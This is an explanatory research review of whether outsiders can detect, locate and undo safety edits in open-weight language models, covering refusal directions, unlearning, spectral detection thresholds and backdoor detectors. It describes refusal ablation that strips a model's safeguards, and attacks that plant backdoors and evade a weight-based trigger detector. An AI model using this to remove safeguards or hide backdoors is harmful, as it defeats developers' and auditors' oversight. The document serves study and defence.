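# Can outsiders detect and reverse safety edits in released model weights?

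## What is a safety edit, and what does an outsider have to work with?

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download and run it. Developers usually want the published model to refuse dangerous requests or to lack certain dangerous knowledge. Much of this comes from training, which can adjust the whole model. A safety edit is a change a developer makes to a small part of the weights shortly before release, when the model is otherwise finished. It can, for example, strengthen the model's refusals or suppress what it can explain about pathogens. The original checkpoint is the weights as they were just before the edit.

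Anyone who downloads the model gets the edited weights, often without the original checkpoint or any description of what changed. The question is whether that person can tell that the model was edited, find the edit and undo it. Developers who hope to limit misuse want the edit to withstand attempts to remove it, while auditors want changes to be visible because editing techniques can also plant misinformation or bias. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to counter that danger in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*.

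### Weights, activations and updates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation, which is typically several thousand long. The activation passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds that update to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. In the MLP, an up-projection matrix expands the list into a longer one, whose entries are the MLP's neurons, and a down-projection matrix shrinks it again.

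These weight matrices are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix $W$ turns an input list $x$ into an output list $Wx$ by taking weighted sums. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every prompt.

An edit replaces $W$ with a new matrix $W'$, and the update is the difference, $\Delta W = W' - W$. Here is a toy case:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\1&3&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\2&4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&2\\1&3&0\\2&5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

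Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $(1,2,1)$, so the update is the product of one column, $u=(1,0,2)$, and one row, $v=(1,2,1)$. This makes it a rank-one matrix, since the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. A rank-one update shifts the output along $u$ by an amount that depends on how far the input points along $v$. The input $(1,0,0)$ gives $(2,1,0)$ before the edit and $(3,1,2)$ after it, a shift of exactly $u$. The input $(1,-1,1)$ is perpendicular to $v$, so its output does not change. This selectivity is much of the appeal of low-rank edits. They are also compact. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-one update to it needs only 8,192 numbers.

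Even in the toy case, $W$ is hard for an outsider to recover from $W'$. Both matrices have full rank, 3. Their difference has rank one, but the outsider does not have that difference, and subtracting some other rank-one matrix from $W'$ would give another good candidate for the original.

The standard tool for looking inside a single matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of strength:

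$$M=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{T}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{T}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strengths. The SVD of $\Delta W$ above has one piece, while the SVD of $W'$ has three, none of which necessarily matches the edit. In practice, rounding alone can give a matrix full rank, so researchers often use the stable rank instead, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and grows as strength spreads over more directions. *GRRR* (2026), a study of how later training reshapes pretrained models, reports that pretrained weight matrices mostly have stable ranks of 109 to 184.

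Developers often produce low-rank updates by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method freezes a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ ($d$ by $r$) and $A$ ($r$ by $k$), with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Their product is the update. Afterwards the developer can merge it, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, describe:

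$$W' = W + BA$$

The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, and the model runs at the same speed. The published file contains only $W'$, with no separate $B$ and $A$ to remove.

### The refusal direction

Several kinds of safety edit build on the finding that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Erasing this direction from the residual stream was enough to stop the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The erasure is called refusal ablation, or "abliteration" among hobbyists.

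Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack the information needed for an answer. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Ablating the safety direction removed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several categories unrelated to safety. The single direction is still an adequate approximation for the edits considered here, which mostly concern harmful requests.

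### What different edits change

The most direct edit strengthens the refusal direction itself. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call theirs Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They estimate the direction $\hat s$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^{T}$$

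Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an average input, the edited matrix adds a little more of the refusal direction than the original did. The edit raised Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful test requests from 81.3% to 99.5% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones from 99.6% to 97.7%. Models that already refused nearly all harmful requests improved very little.

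Training an adapter and merging it into the weights gives a similar result. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models on harmful questions paired with refusals. Rank-one updates to the MLP matrices made the models about as safe as retraining all the weights did, with less damage to their reasoning. The advantage did not carry over to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Other adapters have a higher rank. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its activations on harmful content turn away from their original directions, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements it with rank-16 adapters on every linear layer in layers 0 through 20.

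So an edit can have a very low rank and still touch much of the network. Localized edits change only a small part of it. *SafeEvo* (2026) identifies the MLP neurons that take part in refusal and updates only their rows of the weight matrices, leaving the attention blocks and all other neurons identical to the starting model. A developer can also repurpose a few little-used neurons as decoys for anyone searching for the refusal direction. Another option is to rewrite a single down-projection matrix, as *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) does to make a model say it lacks chosen knowledge.

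Edits that unlearn hazardous knowledge also often change only a few layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Training pushes the activations for hazardous text at one layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large, so that later layers cannot use them. It also keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their old values. Only that layer and the two before it change. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which reuses the method, specifies that the changed weights are the three down-projection matrices. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test by one point. Li and colleagues concede that, with so few layers changed, RMU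 "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Ordinary training changes the weights in a different pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training (which rewards the answers that people or graders prefer). Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all matrices, and in the four models whose ranks the paper reports, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed most of the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a test better suited to the number format and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged,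 compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised training. These checkpoints come mostly from general preference and reasoning training, so they are only a rough guide to dedicated safety training.

In a closer comparison, Xue and Mirzasoleiman let every weight change while training a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse. The updates had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, although a rank-one update had been enough for the same purpose. The rank of a safety update thus depends heavily on the developer's method, and an outsider cannot deduce it from the fact that the model refuses.

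### Five tasks

"Detect and reverse" covers five separate jobs:

- detecting that the weights contain an edit at all;
- locating the layers, matrices or neurons that changed;
- identifying what the edit does, such as which topic it suppresses;
- weight recovery, which means reconstructing the original numbers;
- behavioural recovery, which means getting the original behaviour back, whatever the weights now are.

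An outsider who recovers the exact original weights also achieves most of the other goals, because they can run the original model and subtract one set of weights from the other to locate the edit. Success at the other goals implies little about weight recovery. Suppose someone examining the toy matrix learns that it contains a rank-one edit and learns the directions $u$ and $v$, but not the edit's strength. The original could then be $W'-uv^{T}$ (the right answer) or $W'-\tfrac12uv^{T}$, and they can't tell which from $W'$ alone. They have detected the edit, located it and done much of the work of identifying it, but they haven't recovered the original weights.

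The reverse happens with real models. Suppose an outsider applies refusal ablation to Yi-6B-Chat after ROSI, without knowing that anyone edited the model. Ablation deletes everything the network writes along the refusal direction, including both what ROSI added and what was there before. If it works as well as it did for Arditi and colleagues, the model will now answer requests that the original would have refused. The outsider has removed the safeguard without detecting or locating the edit, and the resulting weights match neither the original model nor the edited one.

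Detecting unlearning, identifying what was removed and recovering it are also separate tasks. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, detected unlearning from a model's outputs with over 90% accuracy, but detection alone does not restore the removed knowledge. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an adversary may be able to infer what a developer removed even when no query retrieves it. In work on planted facts, Youssef and colleagues removed the planted answer more often than they restored the original one.

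### What the outsider holds

How hard each task is depends on what the outsider has besides the edited model. An outsider with only the edited weights can still run any prompt, record activations and decompose any weight matrix. Youssef and colleagues assume that the outsider has neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) assumes that the outsider knows which editing method the developer used but still lacks the original weights. The second assumption is safer for a developer to plan around, since editing methods tend to be public.

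A reference model is a trusted model related to the suspect one, such as an earlier release from the same family. It gives some idea of what unedited weights look like, but subtracting its weights from the suspect model's yields every difference between the two, and the edit may be a small part of that.

Sibling models, which come from the same original checkpoint by different updates, are more informative. If $W'_1=W+M_1$ and $W'_2=W+M_2$, subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown original and leaves $M_1-M_2$, whose rank is at most the sum of the two updates' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues use several siblings to solve for $W$. In 2024 they knew of no model family that came in several versions and also used LoRA for its alignment training.

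An outsider who has the original checkpoint can detect and locate an edit by subtracting the original weights from the released ones, and doesn't need to reverse the edit because they already have the unedited model. Having both versions can also expose what the edit was meant to hide. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts supposedly removed training data, given access to the model from both before and after unlearning.

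Many open-weight families publish a "base model" alongside the chat model, but it is usually not the checkpoint from just before the safety edit. In most papers, a base model is the network straight after pretraining on raw text, before it is trained to follow instructions or refuse. If the developer applied the safety edit after chat training, subtracting the base model's weights from the released weights gives the edit plus all of the chat training. The base model also behaves differently from the pre-edit checkpoint. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found only a weak forerunner of the refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-3, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the direction in the finished model.

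The published base is the true original when the developer applied the edit directly to it, as in the *SafeEvo* procedure. Model families that release their intermediate stages can also supply the original. The Tulu 3 models are available both before and after preference training, so an edit made after preference training would have a public original. The same is true when someone hardens a chat model that is already public. Li and colleagues did this with Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral models. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did it with eight models in *INSEP*, where "base model" means the released, instruction-tuned checkpoint before their defence. In such cases anyone can download the unedited model. Reversal is a real problem only when the developer made the edit before the first release and never published the unedited checkpoint.

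## When does a small edit show up in a weight matrix?

An outsider who has only the edited matrix $W'$ must detect the edit within the sum of the original weights and the edit, so the original weights act as noise and the edit is the signal. The simplest test is to compute the singular values of $W'$ and check whether any is too large to come from the noise. If the original weights are treated as an idealized random matrix, mathematicians know exactly how strong the edit must be for this test to work.

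### One edit in a random matrix

Suppose the original is a square matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. When $n$ is large, its singular values fill a fixed range in a pattern called the Marchenko–Pastur law, which stops sharply at $2s\sqrt n$. Dividing everything by $s\sqrt n$ puts this noise edge at 2. Now add a rank-one edit $\theta uv^T$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors unrelated to the noise and $\theta$ is the strength of the edit in the same units. From the general theorem that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, the largest singular value of the sum tends to

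$$\sigma_1=\begin{cases}\theta+1/\theta & \text{if }\theta>1\\ 2 & \text{if }\theta\le 1\end{cases}$$

An edit with strength $\theta$ below 1 leaves the largest singular value essentially unchanged. A stronger edit pushes one singular value past the edge, and the matching singular vectors partly align with $u$ and $v$. The squared cosine of the angle between each singular vector and its matching direction is $1-1/\theta^2$ above the threshold and zero below it. This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, after the three mathematicians who described it in 2005 for a related kind of matrix.

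The threshold comes from the way the edit mixes with the noise. A direction unrelated to the noise has a small component along every one of the original singular vectors, so only an average over all the original singular values $t$ matters:

$$\varphi(z)=\text{average of }\frac{z}{z^2-t^2}$$

A number $z$ above the noise edge is a singular value of the edited matrix when $\varphi(z)=1/\theta$. The function $\varphi$ equals 1 at the edge and falls as $z$ grows. If $\theta$ is below 1, then $1/\theta$ exceeds 1 and the equation has no solution. For this noise, $\varphi(z)=\tfrac12\left(z-\sqrt{z^2-4}\right)$, so the solution when $\theta$ is above 1 is $z=\theta+1/\theta$. The noise adds $1/\theta$ to the singular value, which makes a visible edit look stronger than it is.

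For a matrix 4,096 wide, the width of Llama-2-7B, whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the unit $s\sqrt n$ is $0.02\times64=1.28$, so the singular values of the noise end at 2.56. The norm of the whole matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 82.

| Strength of the edit | In normalized units | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Share of the matrix's norm |
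|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.56 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 1.28 | 1 | 2.56 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 1.92 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 0.56 | 2.3% |
| 2.56 | 2 | 3.20 | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| 5.12 | 4 | 5.44 | 0.94 | 6.3% |

The test can detect very small edits. An edit at the threshold, spread evenly over the matrix, changes a typical entry by about 0.0003, or 1/64 of the entry's standard deviation, which is too little to notice by looking at single weights. For a matrix of width $n$, the threshold is $1/\sqrt n$ of the matrix's norm, so the test can detect proportionally smaller edits in wider matrices. The theorem describes the limit of infinite width, but at width 4,096 an outlier's position fluctuates only on the order of 1/64 of a unit, so the threshold stays nearly sharp.

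Many MLP matrices are rectangular. For a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the threshold becomes $s(nm)^{1/4}$. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix with the same $s$, the noise's singular values extend to 3.84, and an edit's singular value must exceed 1.81, about 1.1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm, to show up.

An outsider who detects an edit may still be unable to undo most of it. At strength 2.56, the edited matrix's top singular vectors are still 30 degrees off the edit's true directions, and its top singular value is 3.20 instead of 2.56. Subtracting this top component reduces the error, measured as the norm of the difference from the original matrix, from 2.56 to 2.12, which is less than a fifth. Shrinking the component to the best possible size before subtracting it still leaves an error of 1.69.

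### What training does to the noise

Trained weights are only partly random. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that in small networks, most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur law after training, with the learned information in a few large ones. Language models are a harder case. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) found that pretraining reshaped the whole spectrum of their GPT-style language models, whereas in their image classifiers a few outliers separated from an otherwise unchanged bulk. They link the difference to the number of possible outputs, since a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens is far larger than the width of the network.

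The departure from randomness also varies by type of matrix. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B in *Small Singular Values Matter*. In all three models, the query matrices, which help decide what each token attends to, already had large outliers. The attention-output matrices, which write the result back to the residual stream, were much closer to the random law. Random-matrix reasoning should therefore work better on the attention-output matrices, which several safety edits change. The fit is still imperfect, and these matrices also show learned structure in some Pythia layers.

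A large singular value in a released model is usually part of what the model learned. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) set every singular value above a cut-off to zero in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, fell from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their cut-off is loose, since roughly three in ten singular values of a purely random square matrix would exceed it. The result therefore shows that the upper part of the spectrum matters, but is weak evidence of where noise ends. The lower part matters too, since removing an equal number of values from below the cut-off in Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 13 percentage points.

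These natural outliers can easily hide an edit. If the example matrix had the same norm but a stable rank of 109 to 184, the range in *GRRR* for pretrained matrices, its largest singular value would be between 6.0 and 7.8, compared with 2.56 for a purely random matrix. In pure noise, an edit of strength 2.56 would produce a singular value of 3.20, above all the others. Here it might rank tenth or fiftieth, among singular values that look just like it. An edit could also line up with a direction the model already uses. An edit of strength 1 along a singular vector whose value is 7 raises that value to 8, and no one could tell from the edited matrix alone that it used to be 7.

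In the general version of the theorem, the threshold depends on the full distribution of the noise singular values, particularly on how they thin out near the top. An outsider therefore can't apply the figure of 1.28 to a real weight matrix just by measuring the spread of its entries. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetric matrices whose spectrum thins out unusually fast at the edge. In these matrices, the overlap jumps from zero to a substantial value at the threshold. When the matrices are finite, outliers that carry information can appear well before the threshold, with large differences from one sample to the next.

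Real edits also depend on the weights they change, whereas the theorem assumes the two are unrelated. Training makes learned directions depend on the random starting weights, so Lauditi and colleagues had to develop a separate theory for such directions. The refusal-strengthening edit ROSI depends on the weights because its update $\alpha\hat s\bar w^T$ contains the matrix's average row $\bar w$. The rows of a purely random matrix nearly cancel when averaged. The average row of the example matrix would have a length of only about 0.02, so $\alpha$ would have to be about 64 for the update to reach a strength of 1.28. The rows of a trained matrix may not cancel this way, in which case the same $\alpha$ could produce a much stronger update.

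An edit may not act mainly through the largest singular values. Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it on a question-answering task, with no clear loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy dropped sharply. They warn that pruning small singular values from an aligned model could erase its alignment. Their experiment tested ordinary fine-tuning on one small model, so applying the result to safety edits is conjecture, but it is a reason to examine more than the largest singular values.

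### Subtracting the original

The original weights cause all of this difficulty, and subtracting them removes it. Apart from rounding error, only the edit remains, so even a very weak rank-one edit shows up as a single singular value.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured how much the subtraction is worth in *Watch the Weights*. Their method takes the top singular vectors of the weight difference and watches how strongly a running model's activations point along them. It flags a prompt when the alignment leaves the range seen in ordinary traffic. They tried it on five models trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appears. With the starting model subtracted, it flagged 98.7% to 100% of harmful prompts containing the trigger, and less than 1% of ordinary ones. They then ran the same procedure on the singular vectors of the released weights alone:

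| Model | Triggered prompts flagged with subtraction | Flagged without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% |

The results in the right-hand column also include false alarms on about 10% of ordinary prompts, so those for trojan1 and trojan4 are no better than chance. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the models' random initialization caused this. The experiment flags prompts that contain planted triggers, which is different from detecting that a model was edited. For the run without subtraction, Zhong and Raghunathan also narrowed the range that counted as ordinary, which raised the number of false alarms. Narrowing the range could only increase the share of triggered prompts flagged, so the drop for three of the models comes from the missing subtraction.

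Outsiders still have to interpret a clean weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested two safety edits, comparing each edited model with the exact model it started from. They flagged 95% of answers on the targeted topics for a Circuit Breakers model but only 36% for Zephyr after RMU. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the top four singular vectors of each difference into vocabulary tokens, so a person can read what the change promotes.

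Subtracting a model that is only related to the edited one leaves some of the noise in. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same small model and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what stands out in such a difference is common to any fine-tuning of that model. Khilar corrects for this by scoring each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes, and the method finds nothing without that step. Someone looking for a safety edit with only an earlier release for comparison would need a similar set of clean fine-tunes to know which differences are normal.

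### Edits below the threshold

The largest-singular-value test fails when an edit is too weak to produce an outlier, but other tests may still work. How much they help depends on the noise and the shape of the edit.

Detection is hardest when the noise is Gaussian and the edit has no special structure. For symmetric matrices of this kind, *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2016) shows that a test based on the largest eigenvalue (the symmetric counterpart of the largest singular value) can detect the weakest edits that any test can detect reliably. For weaker edits, a statistic computed from the whole spectrum can still do somewhat better than guessing, as *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) discusses.

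Any other noise distribution helps the outsider. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry and colleagues, 2018) proves that the plain test is then never the best one, and that applying a suitable function to each entry first lowers the threshold. It gives an extreme example in which every noise entry is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. An entry of 1.003 can only be 1 plus an edit of 0.003, so anyone can subtract the noise and recover the signal, however weak it is. Something similar could happen to a released model if a developer took weights stored in a coarse number format, edited a few matrices, and saved the edited matrices in a finer format.

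An edit is also easier to detect if it has structure. Suppose a developer changes a single row of the example matrix by a vector of length 0.5, well under half the strength needed for an outlier. Rows of pure noise have a length of 1.28 and vary by only about 1%. The edited row has a length of 1.37, which is 7% more than normal, so comparing row lengths would reveal it. The row edits in *SafeEvo* have this kind of structure. In trained matrices, row lengths also differ for reasons unrelated to edits, so a real comparison would be much less decisive.

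An edit that deletes something can show up among the smallest singular values. To stop a matrix from writing along a direction $\hat s$, a developer can replace $W$ with $W-\hat s\hat s^TW$. In the example, this update has a strength of about 1.28, but it can't create a large outlier because it only removes part of $W$. It does leave a singular value that is zero apart from rounding, with $\hat s$ as its singular vector. If the developer makes the same edit in every layer, the same vector appears in all of them.

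Perry and colleagues show that, for certain kinds of random matrix, some procedures can detect signals too weak for the spectral test, but they are too slow to use in practice, and no known fast algorithm can do the same. All the guarantees above also assume that the examiner knows the statistics of the noise. Nobody knows those statistics for trained weights, so the theory can't guarantee that an edit will be detected or that it is undetectable.

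### Large edits spread over many directions

The threshold applies to each direction of an edit separately, so an edit can be large in total and still produce no outlier. Suppose a developer changes the example matrix along 400 perpendicular directions, with a strength of 1.2 in each. The update has a norm of 24, or 29% of the matrix's norm, but produces no outlier because each direction is below the threshold of 1.28. A rank-one edit a ninth of that size would produce a clear outlier at 3.20.

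Having many directions also raises the bar for each of them. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) worked this out in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* for edits whose rank is a fixed fraction $\tilde r$ of the width. For a square matrix and directions of equal strength, the critical value is approximately

$$\theta_{\text{crit}}^2\approx 1+2.4\,\tilde r^{1/3}$$

The cube root makes the threshold rise quickly. If the edit uses just 1% of the available directions, about 41 in the example, each must have a strength of roughly 1.6 instead of 1.28 before the group separates from the noise.

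Safety training that adjusts all the weights can produce spread-out updates like this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable ranks of 40 to 100, at which the strongest direction carries between a sixth and a tenth of the update's norm. In the example, the whole update would have to reach 10% to 16% of the matrix's norm before even that direction reached 1.28, compared with 1.6% for a rank-one edit.

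A spread-out edit changes the shape of the bulk, the part of the spectrum that comes from noise. Forner and colleagues find that the bulk no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur law once the rank is a fixed fraction of the width. If the unedited weights were random noise, an examiner could detect the edit by comparing the observed spectrum with that law. But pretraining has already moved a language model's spectrum away from the law, so the examiner would need the original checkpoint or closely related models to know what shape to expect.

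## Can methods for finding trojans tell that a model was edited?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, a trojaned chat model might refuse harmful requests unless they contain a certain nonsense word. People who look for trojans face much the same problem as outsiders looking for a safety edit. Both have a model's finished weights and must decide, without knowing how the model was made, whether it contains a deliberate change.

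Researchers look for trojans in three main ways. In trigger search, they run the model on many inputs, or adjust one input step by step, until something sets off the hidden behaviour. In weight classification, they compute a few statistics from the weights and pass them to a classifier trained on clean and trojaned models. In reference comparison, they subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and look for anything unusual in the difference.

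### What TrojAI concluded

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to study how to detect trojans in models. Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams evaluated them on models the builders had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast, takes little computation, and works best on smaller models when the examiner has a reference set. It is much less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a trojan are no longer statistically significant. Trigger search took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models in the programme grew. An outsider with a single large edited model and no reference set is therefore in the situation where weight analysis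 did worst.

Reese and colleagues don't expect trigger search to work on today's language models either. There are too many possible text inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Khilar cites figures from two earlier studies with uneven results. In a public contest, gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia models, roughly as many as random sentences would. A later method detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with no false alarms, using 510 different settings for generating text.

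The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it like a planted trigger. An examiner can therefore find a real weakness that nobody put there. The same ambiguity affects safety edits, since ordinary training also teaches models to refuse.

### Classifiers for LoRA updates

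Weight classification has produced its best scores on LoRA adapters, which people often share as separate files. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the updates to four attention matrices at a single layer. They compute five statistics for each update:

- its largest singular value;
- its norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
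- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into one score. For each of three model families with two to three billion parameters, the researchers calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all of them correctly. However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, and the researchers assumed the attacker would not try to evade this detector.

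They also tested each statistic alone by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two measures of size, the norm and the largest singular value, scored only 0.57 to 0.65 on average, while the three measures of shape scored 0.75 to 0.98. Poisoned updates were hardly larger than clean ones, but they concentrated more of their strength in one direction.

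*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a detector based on the size of an adapter's weight updates. It measures the norm of each update, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across matrices. On 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this score separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly (AUC 1.000).

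These results conflict less than they seem to. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured the size of one attention update at a time, while Lelle measured how unevenly size was spread over the whole adapter. Lelle found the strongest signs of poisoning in the MLP matrices, which the other detector ignores. The clean adapters also differed between the studies. One study trained them on eight datasets, including coding and reasoning problems, so their sizes probably varied for reasons unrelated to poisoning. In the other, every adapter learned the same task, recognizing malicious prompts.

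Neither kind of statistic is a general sign of tampering. In the first study, the best single statistic differed by model family. In the second, the perfect score fell to 0.65 on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, where changing the random seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did. That test had only four clean adapters, so the exact figure is uncertain. On a small Llama model the score was 0.56, though the average norm perfectly separated the six adapters there. Thresholds also didn't carry over between adapter ranks. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

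Both detectors start from the update itself. An examiner with an adapter file already knows what changed and only has to determine whether the change is malicious. Once a developer merges the adapter, an outsider must separate the update from the original weights before computing any of these statistics. For example, a rank-one edit of strength 2.56 could be merged into the 4,096-wide random matrix from the previous section. The largest singular value makes up 100% of the total in the update but about 0.07% in the merged matrix, compared with 0.06% in the unedited one.

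### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar combines reference comparison with a small set of clean models to identify a word from the trigger without running the suspect model. The method assumes that training a model to respond to a certain token must change the model in a way that affects that token unusually strongly.

The examiner first takes the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect model and a clean fine-tune of the same base. The next step is to find out what each token looks like when it reaches layer $l$. To do this, the examiner runs the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the inputs to that layer. With $x_l(k)$ for the average input of token $k$, the score is

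$$s_l(k)=\text{average of }\lVert \Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert,\qquad z_l(k)=\frac{s_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{d_l(k)}$$

The average runs over the matrices that multiply a layer's input, with separate scores for attention and the MLP. The first formula measures how much the weight change alters the layer's response to the token. In the toy case from the first section, the input $(1,0,0)$ would score $\sqrt5$ and $(1,-1,1)$ would score 0. The second formula compares the score with the mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $d_l(k)$ of the same token's scores across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method takes each token's highest $z$ over five early layers and, among alphabetic tokens of at least three letters, reports the one with the highest value. Besides the base model, it needs at least five clean fine-tunes to set the normal range and one more as the reference.

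Khilar tested it on small models trained to answer questions about capital cities. The prompts often included a wrong suggestion from the user, which the models learned to ignore unless the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Other phrases that shared a word with the trigger had no effect, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would fail. Khilar settled on the procedure before the final tests, where it recovered an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

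Some attempts at evasion failed. When the attacker left layers 0 to 5 unchanged, the method still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models, because the signal moved to layers 6 and 8, which it also reads. Two other attacks succeeded:

- The attacker left layers 0 to 12 unchanged during the poisoning and then filled them with harmless changes of normal size. If those layers had stayed exactly equal to the base, the method would have noticed and moved on to later ones. With the filler in place, it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models. When the filler was random noise, the backdoor worked as well as before.
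- The attacker added the trigger's own score to the training loss as a penalty. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths, with no loss of attack success or ordinary accuracy.

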